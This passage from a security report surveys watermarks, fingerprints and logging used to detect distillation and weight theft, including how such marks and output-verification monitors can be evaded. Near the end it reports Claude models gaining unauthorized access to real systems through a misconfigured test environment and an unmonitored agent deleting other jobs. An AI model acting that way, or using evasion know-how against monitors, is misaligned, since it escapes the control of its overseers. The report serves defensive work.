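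The test can easily give a false positive, because models tend to repeat phrases from their prompts and the prompts here contain marked text. When the researchers counted these repetitions, a student model that had never seen marked training data produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming proof of copying. Excluding the repetitions fixed this, and models that had not been trained on marked text then scored as chance predicts.

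Sander and colleagues experimented with small models and with the final stage of a student model's training. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would collect far more than 14 million tokens of text, but that text might still be a small share of a large model's training data.

### Whether the trace lasts

The trace depends heavily on how many previous tokens determine the watermark. With a short window, the same sequences recur often in training, so the student learns which tokens tend to follow them, but with a longer window most sequences are too rare to learn. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 200,000 marked answers and tested a million tokens of its output at a time. The table gives the median p-values.

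| Previous tokens used | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A p-value of 0.58 is typical of a model that has never seen the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues used four previous tokens in their experiments with SynthID-Text, so a student model trained on text with that setting would probably show no detectable trace. A more sensitive test might find one, but Sander and colleagues also found only a faint signal with four tokens, even when all the training text was watermarked. SynthID-Text, the only text watermark known to be in large-scale use, may therefore be of little help against distillation.

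Students that learn from several teachers are harder to trace. When Pan and colleagues mixed equal amounts of text from a green-list teacher and a SynthID-Text teacher, the p-value for the first rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and for the second from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Companies that collect answers from more than one American developer would weaken the evidence in this way, intentionally or not. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had already found that a student can lose a learned watermark when trained further on ordinary text. Pan and colleagues also showed that a distiller can deliberately remove the trace with little loss of quality, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation.

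### Fingerprints made to be learned

Ordinary watermarks leave traces in students by accident. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one for the purpose. The green-list method gives every green token the same bonus, including unlikely ones that make the text worse and that a student may not learn. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in model to predict what a student would learn, and adjust each token's score in proportion to:

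Δ = *q* × (1 − *L*) for a green token, and Δ = −*q* × *L* for a red one

Here *q* is the probability that the stand-in gives the token, and *L* is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. The method therefore mainly raises green tokens that are already likely under the stand-in.

To test a suspected student, the owner measures how often it favours green tokens across *n* different contexts. If the observed share is *s* and chance would give γ, the p-value is at most exp(−2*n*(*s* − γ)²). With γ at 50% and *s* at 52%, this bound is 0.45 for 1,000 contexts, which is too weak to be useful evidence. For 10,000 contexts it falls to 0.0003, so even a slight preference can be convincing if the owner can query the student enough times.

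In a test on school mathematics problems, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 when the researchers adjusted both methods so that the teacher solved the same share of problems. It also worked on dialogue and code, and when the student was a different kind of model from the stand-in. A p-value of 0.01 is still not enough to accuse a company of copying, because an owner who tested 100 innocent models at that level could expect as many as one false positive. A stronger mark gives better evidence but makes the teacher's answers worse.

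Xu and colleagues suggest limiting that drawback by marking only traffic that already looks like distillation. The mark then depends on the usage detectors that choose the traffic. If they find only some of the accounts in a campaign, the student will learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the trace will be weaker. But if the provider uses a separate secret key for the suspicious accounts, finding that key's pattern in a student would show that its training data came through those accounts. A mark shared by all customers can't show this, because honest users post a model's answers online, where anyone may collect them as training data.

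Watermarking a model's answers doesn't necessarily make them less useful for training. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), student models trained on a larger model's watermarked reasoning did as well on two sets of mathematics problems as one trained on unmarked reasoning. A distiller would therefore see no drop in performance that could alert it to the watermark or lead it to stop.

Two other methods try to detect distillation without a watermark. *Poster* (2026) proposes training two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's answers and one on independent correct answers, and checking which group the suspect resembles more. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) ranks possible teachers by how closely the suspect matches them. It warns that with about 200 prompts, even a negligible resemblance can look statistically significant for an undistilled model. The method therefore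 requires that the resemblance exceed a preset threshold and that two separate sets of prompts identify the same teacher.

These methods can examine models trained before a watermark was added, but their false positive rates depend on having the right comparison models. Two companies that train on much of the same public text may produce similar models without copying each other. A watermark test avoids this problem because the owner chose the secret key at random, so a student model that wasn't trained on the watermarked outputs should not favor that key's green tokens over any other key's.

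This could make watermark evidence more persuasive than the account data behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's public accusations. A court or an independent laboratory with the key could repeat the test without seeing any customer's details. But the evidence comes late, because the owner can't test the student model until it has some access to it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign in its own traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, when Anthropic could not yet have tested that model for a watermark.

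## Marks and fingerprints in the weights

A copied model is easier to recognize than one trained on another model's answers, because the copy starts out with the same weights as the original. A developer can build a weight mark into the model before anyone else receives it, or look for a natural fingerprint, a feature the model already has and its copies inherit. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that adding a mark can harm a model's performance and can't protect a model that other people already have. A natural fingerprint has neither drawback, but the developer must find out how often unrelated models share it by chance.

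The choice of test also depends on whether the thief publishes the stolen model's weights or sells access to the model, which reveals only its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that tests are much more reliable with the weights than with answers alone, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next.

Comparing files byte by byte can identify a stolen model only if the thief left the files unchanged, and most people who take a model alter it. A useful mark or fingerprint therefore has to survive the usual changes, which *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists as fine-tuning (further training), quantization (storing each weight less precisely), pruning (removing parts of the model) and merging (combining its weights with another model's).

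### Secret questions

One kind of mark is a secret question with an answer that no other model would give. In 2018, Adi and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers by training them to give preset labels to a set of secret pictures.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the idea to text. The researchers wrote ten questions, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese names of Pokémon characters and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog. They trained each model on these ten pairs together with 50 ordinary instructions, so that it would behave normally on other questions. Marking a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one processor. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it the ten questions and counts how many times it gives the hedgehog answer.

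The researchers marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on public collections of instructions or conversations, as an unauthorized user might, producing 51 altered models. When they added the mark by training all of a model's weights, ten of the 11 models gave the secret answer only 32% to 44% of the time after fine-tuning, and the other gave it 78% of the time. With a version that uses a small private add-on, every model gave the secret answer 100% of the time. But the developer needs the suspect's weights to attach the add-on, so this version doesn't work on a model that runs behind a website.

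For that situation, the researchers rewrote the questions as conversations and trained the models only on the answers. Of the 12 fine-tuned models, 11 then gave every secret answer and one gave 75% of them. None gave a secret answer to ordinary questions, but some gave one to strings that resembled the secret ones, in one case 36% of the time. This makes it easier for a stranger to find the mark by accident.

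Suppose an innocent model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving the secret answer to a question. If its answers are independent, the chance that it matches on three questions is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. But the answers may not be independent in the hedgehog design, because all ten questions have the same answer. An innocent model that answers one gibberish question with "hedgehog" would probably answer the others the same way. If one innocent model in 1,000 did this, the chance of three accidental matches would be one in 1,000, a million times higher than if the answers were independent. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a different random answer for each question.

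Asking more questions helps when fine-tuning has weakened the mark. If a copy still has a 40% chance of giving each expected answer, it will match on three out of three questions only 6% of the time. If the developer instead asks ten questions and requires at least three matches, the copy will pass that threshold 83% of the time, and an unrelated model will pass it only about once in eight million tests. These figures also assume that the answers are independent.

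The developer also needs spare questions, since whoever runs the suspect model can see a question and block it afterwards. By 2025 researchers had embedded thousands of pairs in a single model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) note that embedding more pairs makes it harder to avoid damaging the model. They also found that a host trying to avoid recognition could defeat ten recent methods, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to match.

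The developer must also convince other people. A dishonest company could search a competitor's model for odd answers and claim to have planted them. *Instructional Fingerprinting* suggests involving a trusted third party, who could keep a record of the pairs dated before the model's release.

### A private family history

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, replaced the secret answers with a body of private knowledge. They invented two families with six members in all, gave each person an occupation, a personality, habits and relatives, and generated more than 300 stories about them. They trained the model on these stories. To test a suspect model, they give it the first half of each story and measure how closely its continuation matches the real second half, and they do the same with ordinary texts that weren't part of the mark.

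The result is the chance that a randomly chosen private story gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary text. It should be about 50% for a model that was not trained on the stories and 100% for one that has memorized them perfectly. The result was 100% for marked versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and 55% for an unmarked Llama 2. When the researchers merged the marked Llama 2 with a mathematics model, the result stayed near 100% for every method and proportion they tried.

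Fine-tuning damaged the mark more. After training on three public data sets, Qwen 2.5 scored 92% to 100%, Llama 3 scored 73% to 81%, and Llama 2 scored 62% to 98%. The lowest score is only seven percentage points above the unmarked model's 55%. Xu and colleagues give a result for only one unmarked model, so it isn't clear what threshold would keep false accusations rare.

They also tested the hedgehog method and found that fine-tuning completely removed its fingerprint from Llama 2 and Llama 3, although its inventors had reported that the fingerprint almost always survived in their best version. The two teams fine-tuned their models differently, and researchers have less reason to set up a competitor's method carefully than their own. One laboratory's survival rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a fingerprint would survive a thief's fine-tuning.

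Merging can damage other marks more, because it dilutes the marked weights. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that a mark made by editing selected weights survived quantization almost perfectly. But when the researchers merged marked models with an unmarked one, the marks they tested survived less often as the unmarked model's share grew.

### Comparing the weights

For a tester who has both models' weights, the distance between them is a misleading sign of whether one model descends from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting* measured the average distance from Llama 2 to other models of the same design. The distance was 189 for Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2, but only 145 for Amber, which a different group trained from scratch.

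Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a better way to compare models, using the small computing units inside them. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 1 with unit 500, along with all their connections, would not change the model's answers. Training normally starts from random weights, so if two developers train models separately, unit 1 in one model should be no more similar to unit 1 in the other than to unit 500. But if one model began as a copy of the other, its unit 1 will usually still resemble the original's unit 1, even after long fine-tuning.

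The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value. A developer who makes an accusation only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly accuse one independent model in 1,000, whatever data either model was trained on.

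Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama's 7-billion-parameter design. For the 69 related pairs, their best tests gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. These pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, even though the fine-tuning between them used more than a third as much text as Llama 2's original training. To check for false alarms, the researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. The smallest of 16 p-values was 0.027, unremarkable among so many.

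The exact calculation fails if a thief has disguised the weights or changed the model's design. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for such cases. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread roughly as chance would predict. It can also locate copied parts. When Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it kept some of the layers, and the test identified which ones.

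Neither test flags distillation as copying, because a student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent. This is useful in a dispute, since a match points to copied weights rather than training on another model's answers.

### Comparing activity inside the models

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text. The method, called Functional Network Fingerprint, borrows a technique from brain imaging and has five steps:

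1. The tester gives both models the same ten passages from Wikipedia.
2. At each token, the tester records how active each unit is in one layer of each model.
3. A statistical procedure called independent component analysis finds 64 groups of units in each model that tend to become active together.
4. For each group, the tester calculates how its average activity rises and falls through each passage.
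5. The tester compares every group in one model with every group in the other. The score is the highest correlation between any two groups, averaged over the ten passages.

Two models with the same origin should have at least one pair of groups that rise and fall together, even if the models differ in size. Liu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong.

| Models compared | Score |
|---|---|
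| Llama 2 and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Llama 2's chat version and four other models fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Two models and versions of them with half the weights pruned | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| A merged model and each of its three parents | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B and a model made by adding layers to it | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and three other Qwen models | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Seven pairs of unrelated models | 0.17 to 0.38 |

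The method separated all the altered copies from the unrelated models, but one pruned copy only just reached 0.5. Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.54 when compared with each other. If Alibaba trained those two separately, a score near 0.5 could mean either a badly damaged copy or another model by the same company. The score is also a poor measure of how much someone has changed a model. Vicuna scored lowest of the four fine-tuned models, even though it had received far less extra training than the other three.

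Seven unrelated pairs are also too few to establish a false positive rate. Even if the method wrongly matched a fifth of all unrelated pairs, it would have a 21% chance of producing no false matches in seven.

*SELF* (2025) reports false positives more usefully, for three other methods that need the weights. The researchers tested the methods on 65 models descended from seven originals, setting each method to wrongly match 1% of unrelated models. At that setting, the methods recognized 62.7%, 88.8% and, for the researchers' own method, 97.9% of the related models. All three missed a model whose makers had merged in only a small share of TinyLlama, one of the originals.

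### When only the answers are available

A natural fingerprint can also appear in what a model writes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that models retain recent training text better than older text. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and a developer that records it has something like a secret key. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the training data. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, texts from late in the training will tend to get higher probabilities. An independent model's probabilities should be unrelated to the order, even if that model trained on the same texts, so this test also gives an exact p-value.

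The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training records. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text, which many commercial services don't reveal. A tester can estimate them from its answers, but that takes more requests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text whose source they couldn't query, such as posts from a social media account. One method can work with a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time. For a model that cost $100 million to train, each repeat of the last 1% would cost about $1 million. Another method requires no retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens, more than most accounts ever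 post.

Writing style is a clue that takes less effort to check. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 questions from eight models, each from a different family. A simple classifier identified the source of a single answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed formatting and punctuation.

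Style is more useful for finding suspects than for proving a case. The classifier can only choose among its eight models, so it will attribute text from any other model to one of them. A different style doesn't rule out a suspect either. Modarres and colleagues tested three smaller models derived from larger ones, and could tell each from its parent model 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. A thief's fine-tuning might change a stolen model's style just as much.

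### A different mark for each recipient

These tests can show that a model is a copy, but not whose copy was leaked. A developer may give its weights to a cloud company that hosts the model, a business partner or a government testing institute. If it trains different secret questions into each recipient's copy, it can ask a leaked model all of them and see whose questions get the planted answers. With 40 recipients, three questions each and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental match on each question, the chance of also matching an innocent recipient is about 40 in a billion, again assuming independence. The developer should mark its own internal copies as well, because otherwise a copy leaked by its staff won't match any set of questions. As with a canary credential, the mark identifies the copy that was leaked but not the person who leaked it.

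Recipients who suspect a mark can try to hide it by combining their copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks identified a single leaker about as well as a more elaborate method did, but failed when several recipients combined their copies. The remedy is to give recipients overlapping patterns of marks, similar to those that can identify people who combine watermarked texts.

*ZK-Trace* (2026) tested such patterns in groups of ten recipients and traced all 160 unmixed copies to the right recipient. After averaging the weights of two copies, it identified a culprit in 712 of 720 cases. It never named an innocent recipient in those 720 cases, so the true rate of false accusations is probably below about 0.4%.

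Both studies concern federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together and each receives copies during training. *BlackCATT* mentions that a dishonest participant could also leak an early copy, when the model is slightly worse but the mark is weaker. The models in *ZK-Trace* classify images or detect interference with satellite navigation, and they are tiny compared with a language model. The *ZK-Trace* results therefore don't establish that a recipient's mark would survive in a large model that someone has leaked, fine-tuned and merged.

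### Miqu, Llama 3-V and Pangu

In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged that an employee of one of the company's early-access customers had leaked it. Mensch said the copy had a watermark, but did not say whether the watermark identified the customer.

Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this from the weights. Their test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for miqu and Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for two other models of the same design. They could run this comparison because Llama 2's weights are public. Outsiders couldn't have used the test to show that miqu was Mistral's, because they had no official copy of Mistral's model to compare with miqu.

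An unusual skill exposed another copy later that year. A group of Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that interprets images, as their own work. Both Llama 3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from a Chinese team, could read ancient Chinese characters on a collection of bamboo slips. The Chinese team had trained its model on unpublished scans of the slips. The two models also made some of the same mistakes. According to Nasery and colleagues, Llama 3-V was derived from the Chinese model without proper credit, and public scrutiny led to its withdrawal. A skill learned from private data can help identify a copy much as a secret question does, although nobody had planned this one for that purpose.

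Other comparisons are disputed. Shao and colleagues mention several studies suggesting that a well-known open model may derive from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They don't name the model, but the public argument in July 2025 was about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. An anonymous group claimed that statistics of its weights were too similar to Qwen's to be coincidence. Huawei replied that it had developed and trained the model itself rather than further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used.

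A similarity score alone can't settle such a dispute, because independent models may also score high. Liu and colleagues tested an older method, REEF, and found that it gave two unrelated models a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 but a heavily pruned copy and its original only 0.001. An independent laboratory could produce better evidence with a test whose false positive rate it had measured on many unrelated models of similar design.

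### Copies that nobody can test

All these methods start with a suspect model. Shao and colleagues do not cover how to find suspects in their survey, but say that the search may depend on clues such as similar performance or the same number of parameters.

A developer could automatically search some of the public market for copies of its model. Sending three secret questions a week to each of 10,000 services that offer a model would take only 30,000 short requests a week. The developer would notice a copy within a week of its appearance, provided that the mark had survived and the host hadn't blocked the questions. This search could reach a transfer station that sold a stolen model under another name, because its business depends on answering strangers.

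Every test needs the suspect model's weights, its answers or at least some text it has written. A criminal group or government that runs stolen weights on its own machines need not provide any of these. Even if a mark survives in the copy, nobody may ever get to test for it, so the theft could go undiscovered indefinitely. The developer's best chance of learning about such a theft is to catch the copying as it happens.

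## Signs that weights are being copied

A developer has to rely on its storage and network logs to catch weights being copied as it happens, because a stolen copy running elsewhere sends the developer no requests.

### Unusual reads and large transfers

Developers usually keep finished models in a registry, which stores each version and supplies it to the servers that run it. Zhang and colleagues describe a theft in which a malicious insider uses compromised credentials to download the latest weights from the registry. The insider never sends the model a prompt, so detectors that examine customers' requests can't reveal the theft. They recommend looking for downloads much larger than the data returned by a routine request for a model's details, and for large registry reads followed by transfers of similar size to outside storage. They also suggest an alert when someone moves an experimental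 model into production without the usual approval, because this may move its files somewhere they are easier to steal.

A large read is weak evidence by itself, because every server that starts running a model has to load it. If servers load a two-terabyte model 1,000 times a day, stealing one copy adds only 0.1% to the 2,000 terabytes they read. Which account read the weights is more informative than how much it read. If only the servers' own accounts normally read the weights, a read by an employee's account deserves an immediate check.

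Alarms are much less likely to be false if they require both an unusual read of the weights and an unusual outbound transfer. Suppose each occurs in one hour out of 100. An alarm on just one of these events would go off about every four days. If the events are unrelated, they will fall in the same hour only about once every 14 months. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because moving a model to a new data centre causes both events, but the developer can check those alarms against its own plans. The developer should also compare events over several days, since a copy may sit on an internal machine before it leaves. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these signals, so their false positive rate is unknown.

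The signals also cover only the places the developer monitors. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though the speaker expects them to confine weights to data centres.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the transfer speed. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or about 23 days at one megabyte a second.

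Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days falls between the two copying times. An intruder who started copying at once and went unnoticed for 14 days could copy the whole model 60 times at the higher speed, but only about 60% of it at the lower speed. That partial copy would probably not run, because every answer normally requires calculations in all of a model's layers.

The last column of the table uses the hypothetical curve from the discussion of breach statistics, which has a median of 14 days and a mean of 183 days.

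| Transfer speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share of intrusions that last at least that long |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 96% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 79% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 41% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 11% |

This estimate of how many thieves would finish copying the weights is too high if they must first spend days finding them. It is too low if many intrusions are never discovered, because the curve covers only discovered ones.

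A limit on outbound transfer speed makes the theft less conspicuous each day, but it also makes the copying take longer, which can improve the overall chance of detecting the theft before it is complete. At one megabyte a second, the theft adds 86 gigabytes to a day's outbound traffic. If legitimate traffic has a standard deviation of 86 gigabytes a day, the cumulative-sum rule for usage alarms would detect the theft after about ten days, when 45% of the model had been copied. At 100 megabytes a second, a daily check would certainly reveal the increase, but perhaps 18 hours after the copy was complete.

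The limit also gives staff time to react. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic contained unauthorized use of its models within 90 minutes of learning of it. In 90 minutes, a thief could move 540 gigabytes, more than a quarter of the model, at 100 megabytes a second, but only 5.4 gigabytes at one megabyte a second.

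These benefits depend on limiting the total that leaves the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had a separate limit of one megabyte a second, the attacker could copy out two terabytes in just over three minutes. An attacker may also accept a smaller, less precise version of the model. With a limit of one megabyte a second for the whole network, a version a quarter of the size would take less than six days to copy out instead of 23.

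### Anthropic's limits and RAND's security levels

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic as part of its protections for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

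The limits remain in place, and Anthropic lists them among ten notable controls in its February 2026 risk report. It says they make copying multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The other controls include approval by a second employee, central logs with automatic anomaly detection, and a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. Another rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

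*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next risk report, finds the same ten controls. Anthropic has removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Its public descriptions also give no figure for the speed limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They aren't designed to stop governments that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. They also aren't designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", a broad category that covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The insider in Zhang and colleagues' example could easily be one of them. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it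 nor any other frontier developer can yet protect weights against the most capable governments. It also expects theft to become more attractive as developers make distillation and false accounts harder to use.

The usual scale for such protections comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It also defines five security levels, which Rinberg and colleagues summarize as follows.

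| Security level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those attackers |

Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3, belongs to a different scale, so it doesn't mean that the company meets RAND's level 3. RAND's levels also don't specify how soon a developer would notice a theft.

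RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes what level 5 might require. The design divides a data centre into strictly separated parts and uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction. It also requires fixed software and very limited connections to the outside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and trials rather than for general use.

Bandwidth limits work because weights are so large. These limits do little to protect training methods, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

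### Checking the answers that leave

A server that runs a model has to send answers to customers, so a developer can't block all outbound traffic. Rinberg and colleagues studied how to detect a compromised server that hides pieces of the weights in those answers. Their method relies on the fact that a model's random choices come from a seed, a number the developer can record. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same answer. The check has four steps:

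1. The developer logs each prompt and answer with its seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample and calculates which token the model should have produced at each position.
3. It scores how plausible each difference is as an ordinary rounding error, since even honest servers don't reproduce every calculation exactly.
4. The security team investigates if the differences are too large to explain in this way.

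Rounding errors left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions, so a thief can hide little data in the answers without being detected. The trusted server can check all the tokens of an answer at once, which is faster than generating them, and it needs to check only a small sample of answers. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers. If 1% of them carry stolen data, a check of 0.02% of all answers would include about 1,000 that do.

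The researchers tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being detected, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. Copying a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the model may have lost much of its commercial value, although a model that is good at hacking could still be dangerous.

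The paper gives two false positive rates for this result, below 1% in the summary and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The difference matters because the method judges individual tokens. In honest answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would flag five tokens per answer on average, while 0.01% would flag one token in every 20 answers. Even the lower rate would flag 25 million tokens a day in a service that sent 500 million such answers daily, so the developer needs a way to combine the evidence.

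Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, first tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classified as dangerous. Within 250 answers, this rule flagged at least 98% of honest sequences of answers, and it missed one kind of attack completely. They then developed a test that keeps a running total, which starts at 1. After each answer, the test multiplies the total by:

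1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight that the test sets from earlier answers. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the total by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. Four suspicious answers in a row raise the total from 1 to about 915, above the alarm threshold of 200. The full test averages seven such totals, each with a different definition of "suspicious".

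For an honest server, the total doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. Allowing for a possible error in q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitoring lasts. The cumulative-sum rule will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. The 1% limit holds only while the prompts and the server software resemble those the developer used to estimate q. A developer that monitored 10,000 servers separately could expect up to 100 false alarms over their lifetimes.

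The new test caught the attack that the simpler rule had missed. It did so in all 1,000 simulated sequences for each of four models, after a median of six to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers built the sequences by resampling recorded answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials. Against an attacker who knew more about the system, the test worked well on two models but detected almost nothing on the other two within 250 answers.

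Some of the undetected attacks leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker would need nearly six years to extract two terabytes of weights from a model that outputs a terabyte of text a day, assuming four bytes per token. Stealing the whole model this way would be impractical, but an attacker could still extract a password or other short secret.

Verifying a model's answers protects only against weights being smuggled out in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs are complete, that the attacker can't predict which answers the developer will check, and that the checking server is secure. They also exclude physical theft and uploads from an employee's laptop, so a developer still needs to monitor its storage and other outbound traffic.

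### What the public record can prove

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights as of early December 2026. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, not of stealing weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic says nobody took weights in the April incident, when contractors used a key they weren't entitled to. The weights of Mistral's miqu prototype are confirmed to have leaked, but the leak became known because someone published the file.

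The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose each theft has a 10% chance of being discovered and made public, independently of the others. The chance that none would be public is 73% after three thefts and 35% after ten. Under California's law, a developer that discovers a theft also may not have to report it.

Recent incidents show how long a developer can overlook evidence in its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models, in tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems through a badly configured test environment. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest case went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

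The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that was working without monitoring on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered the gap in monitoring only because the agent deleted many other jobs. Copying a model's weights may be even harder to notice, because the original stays in place and nothing stops working.
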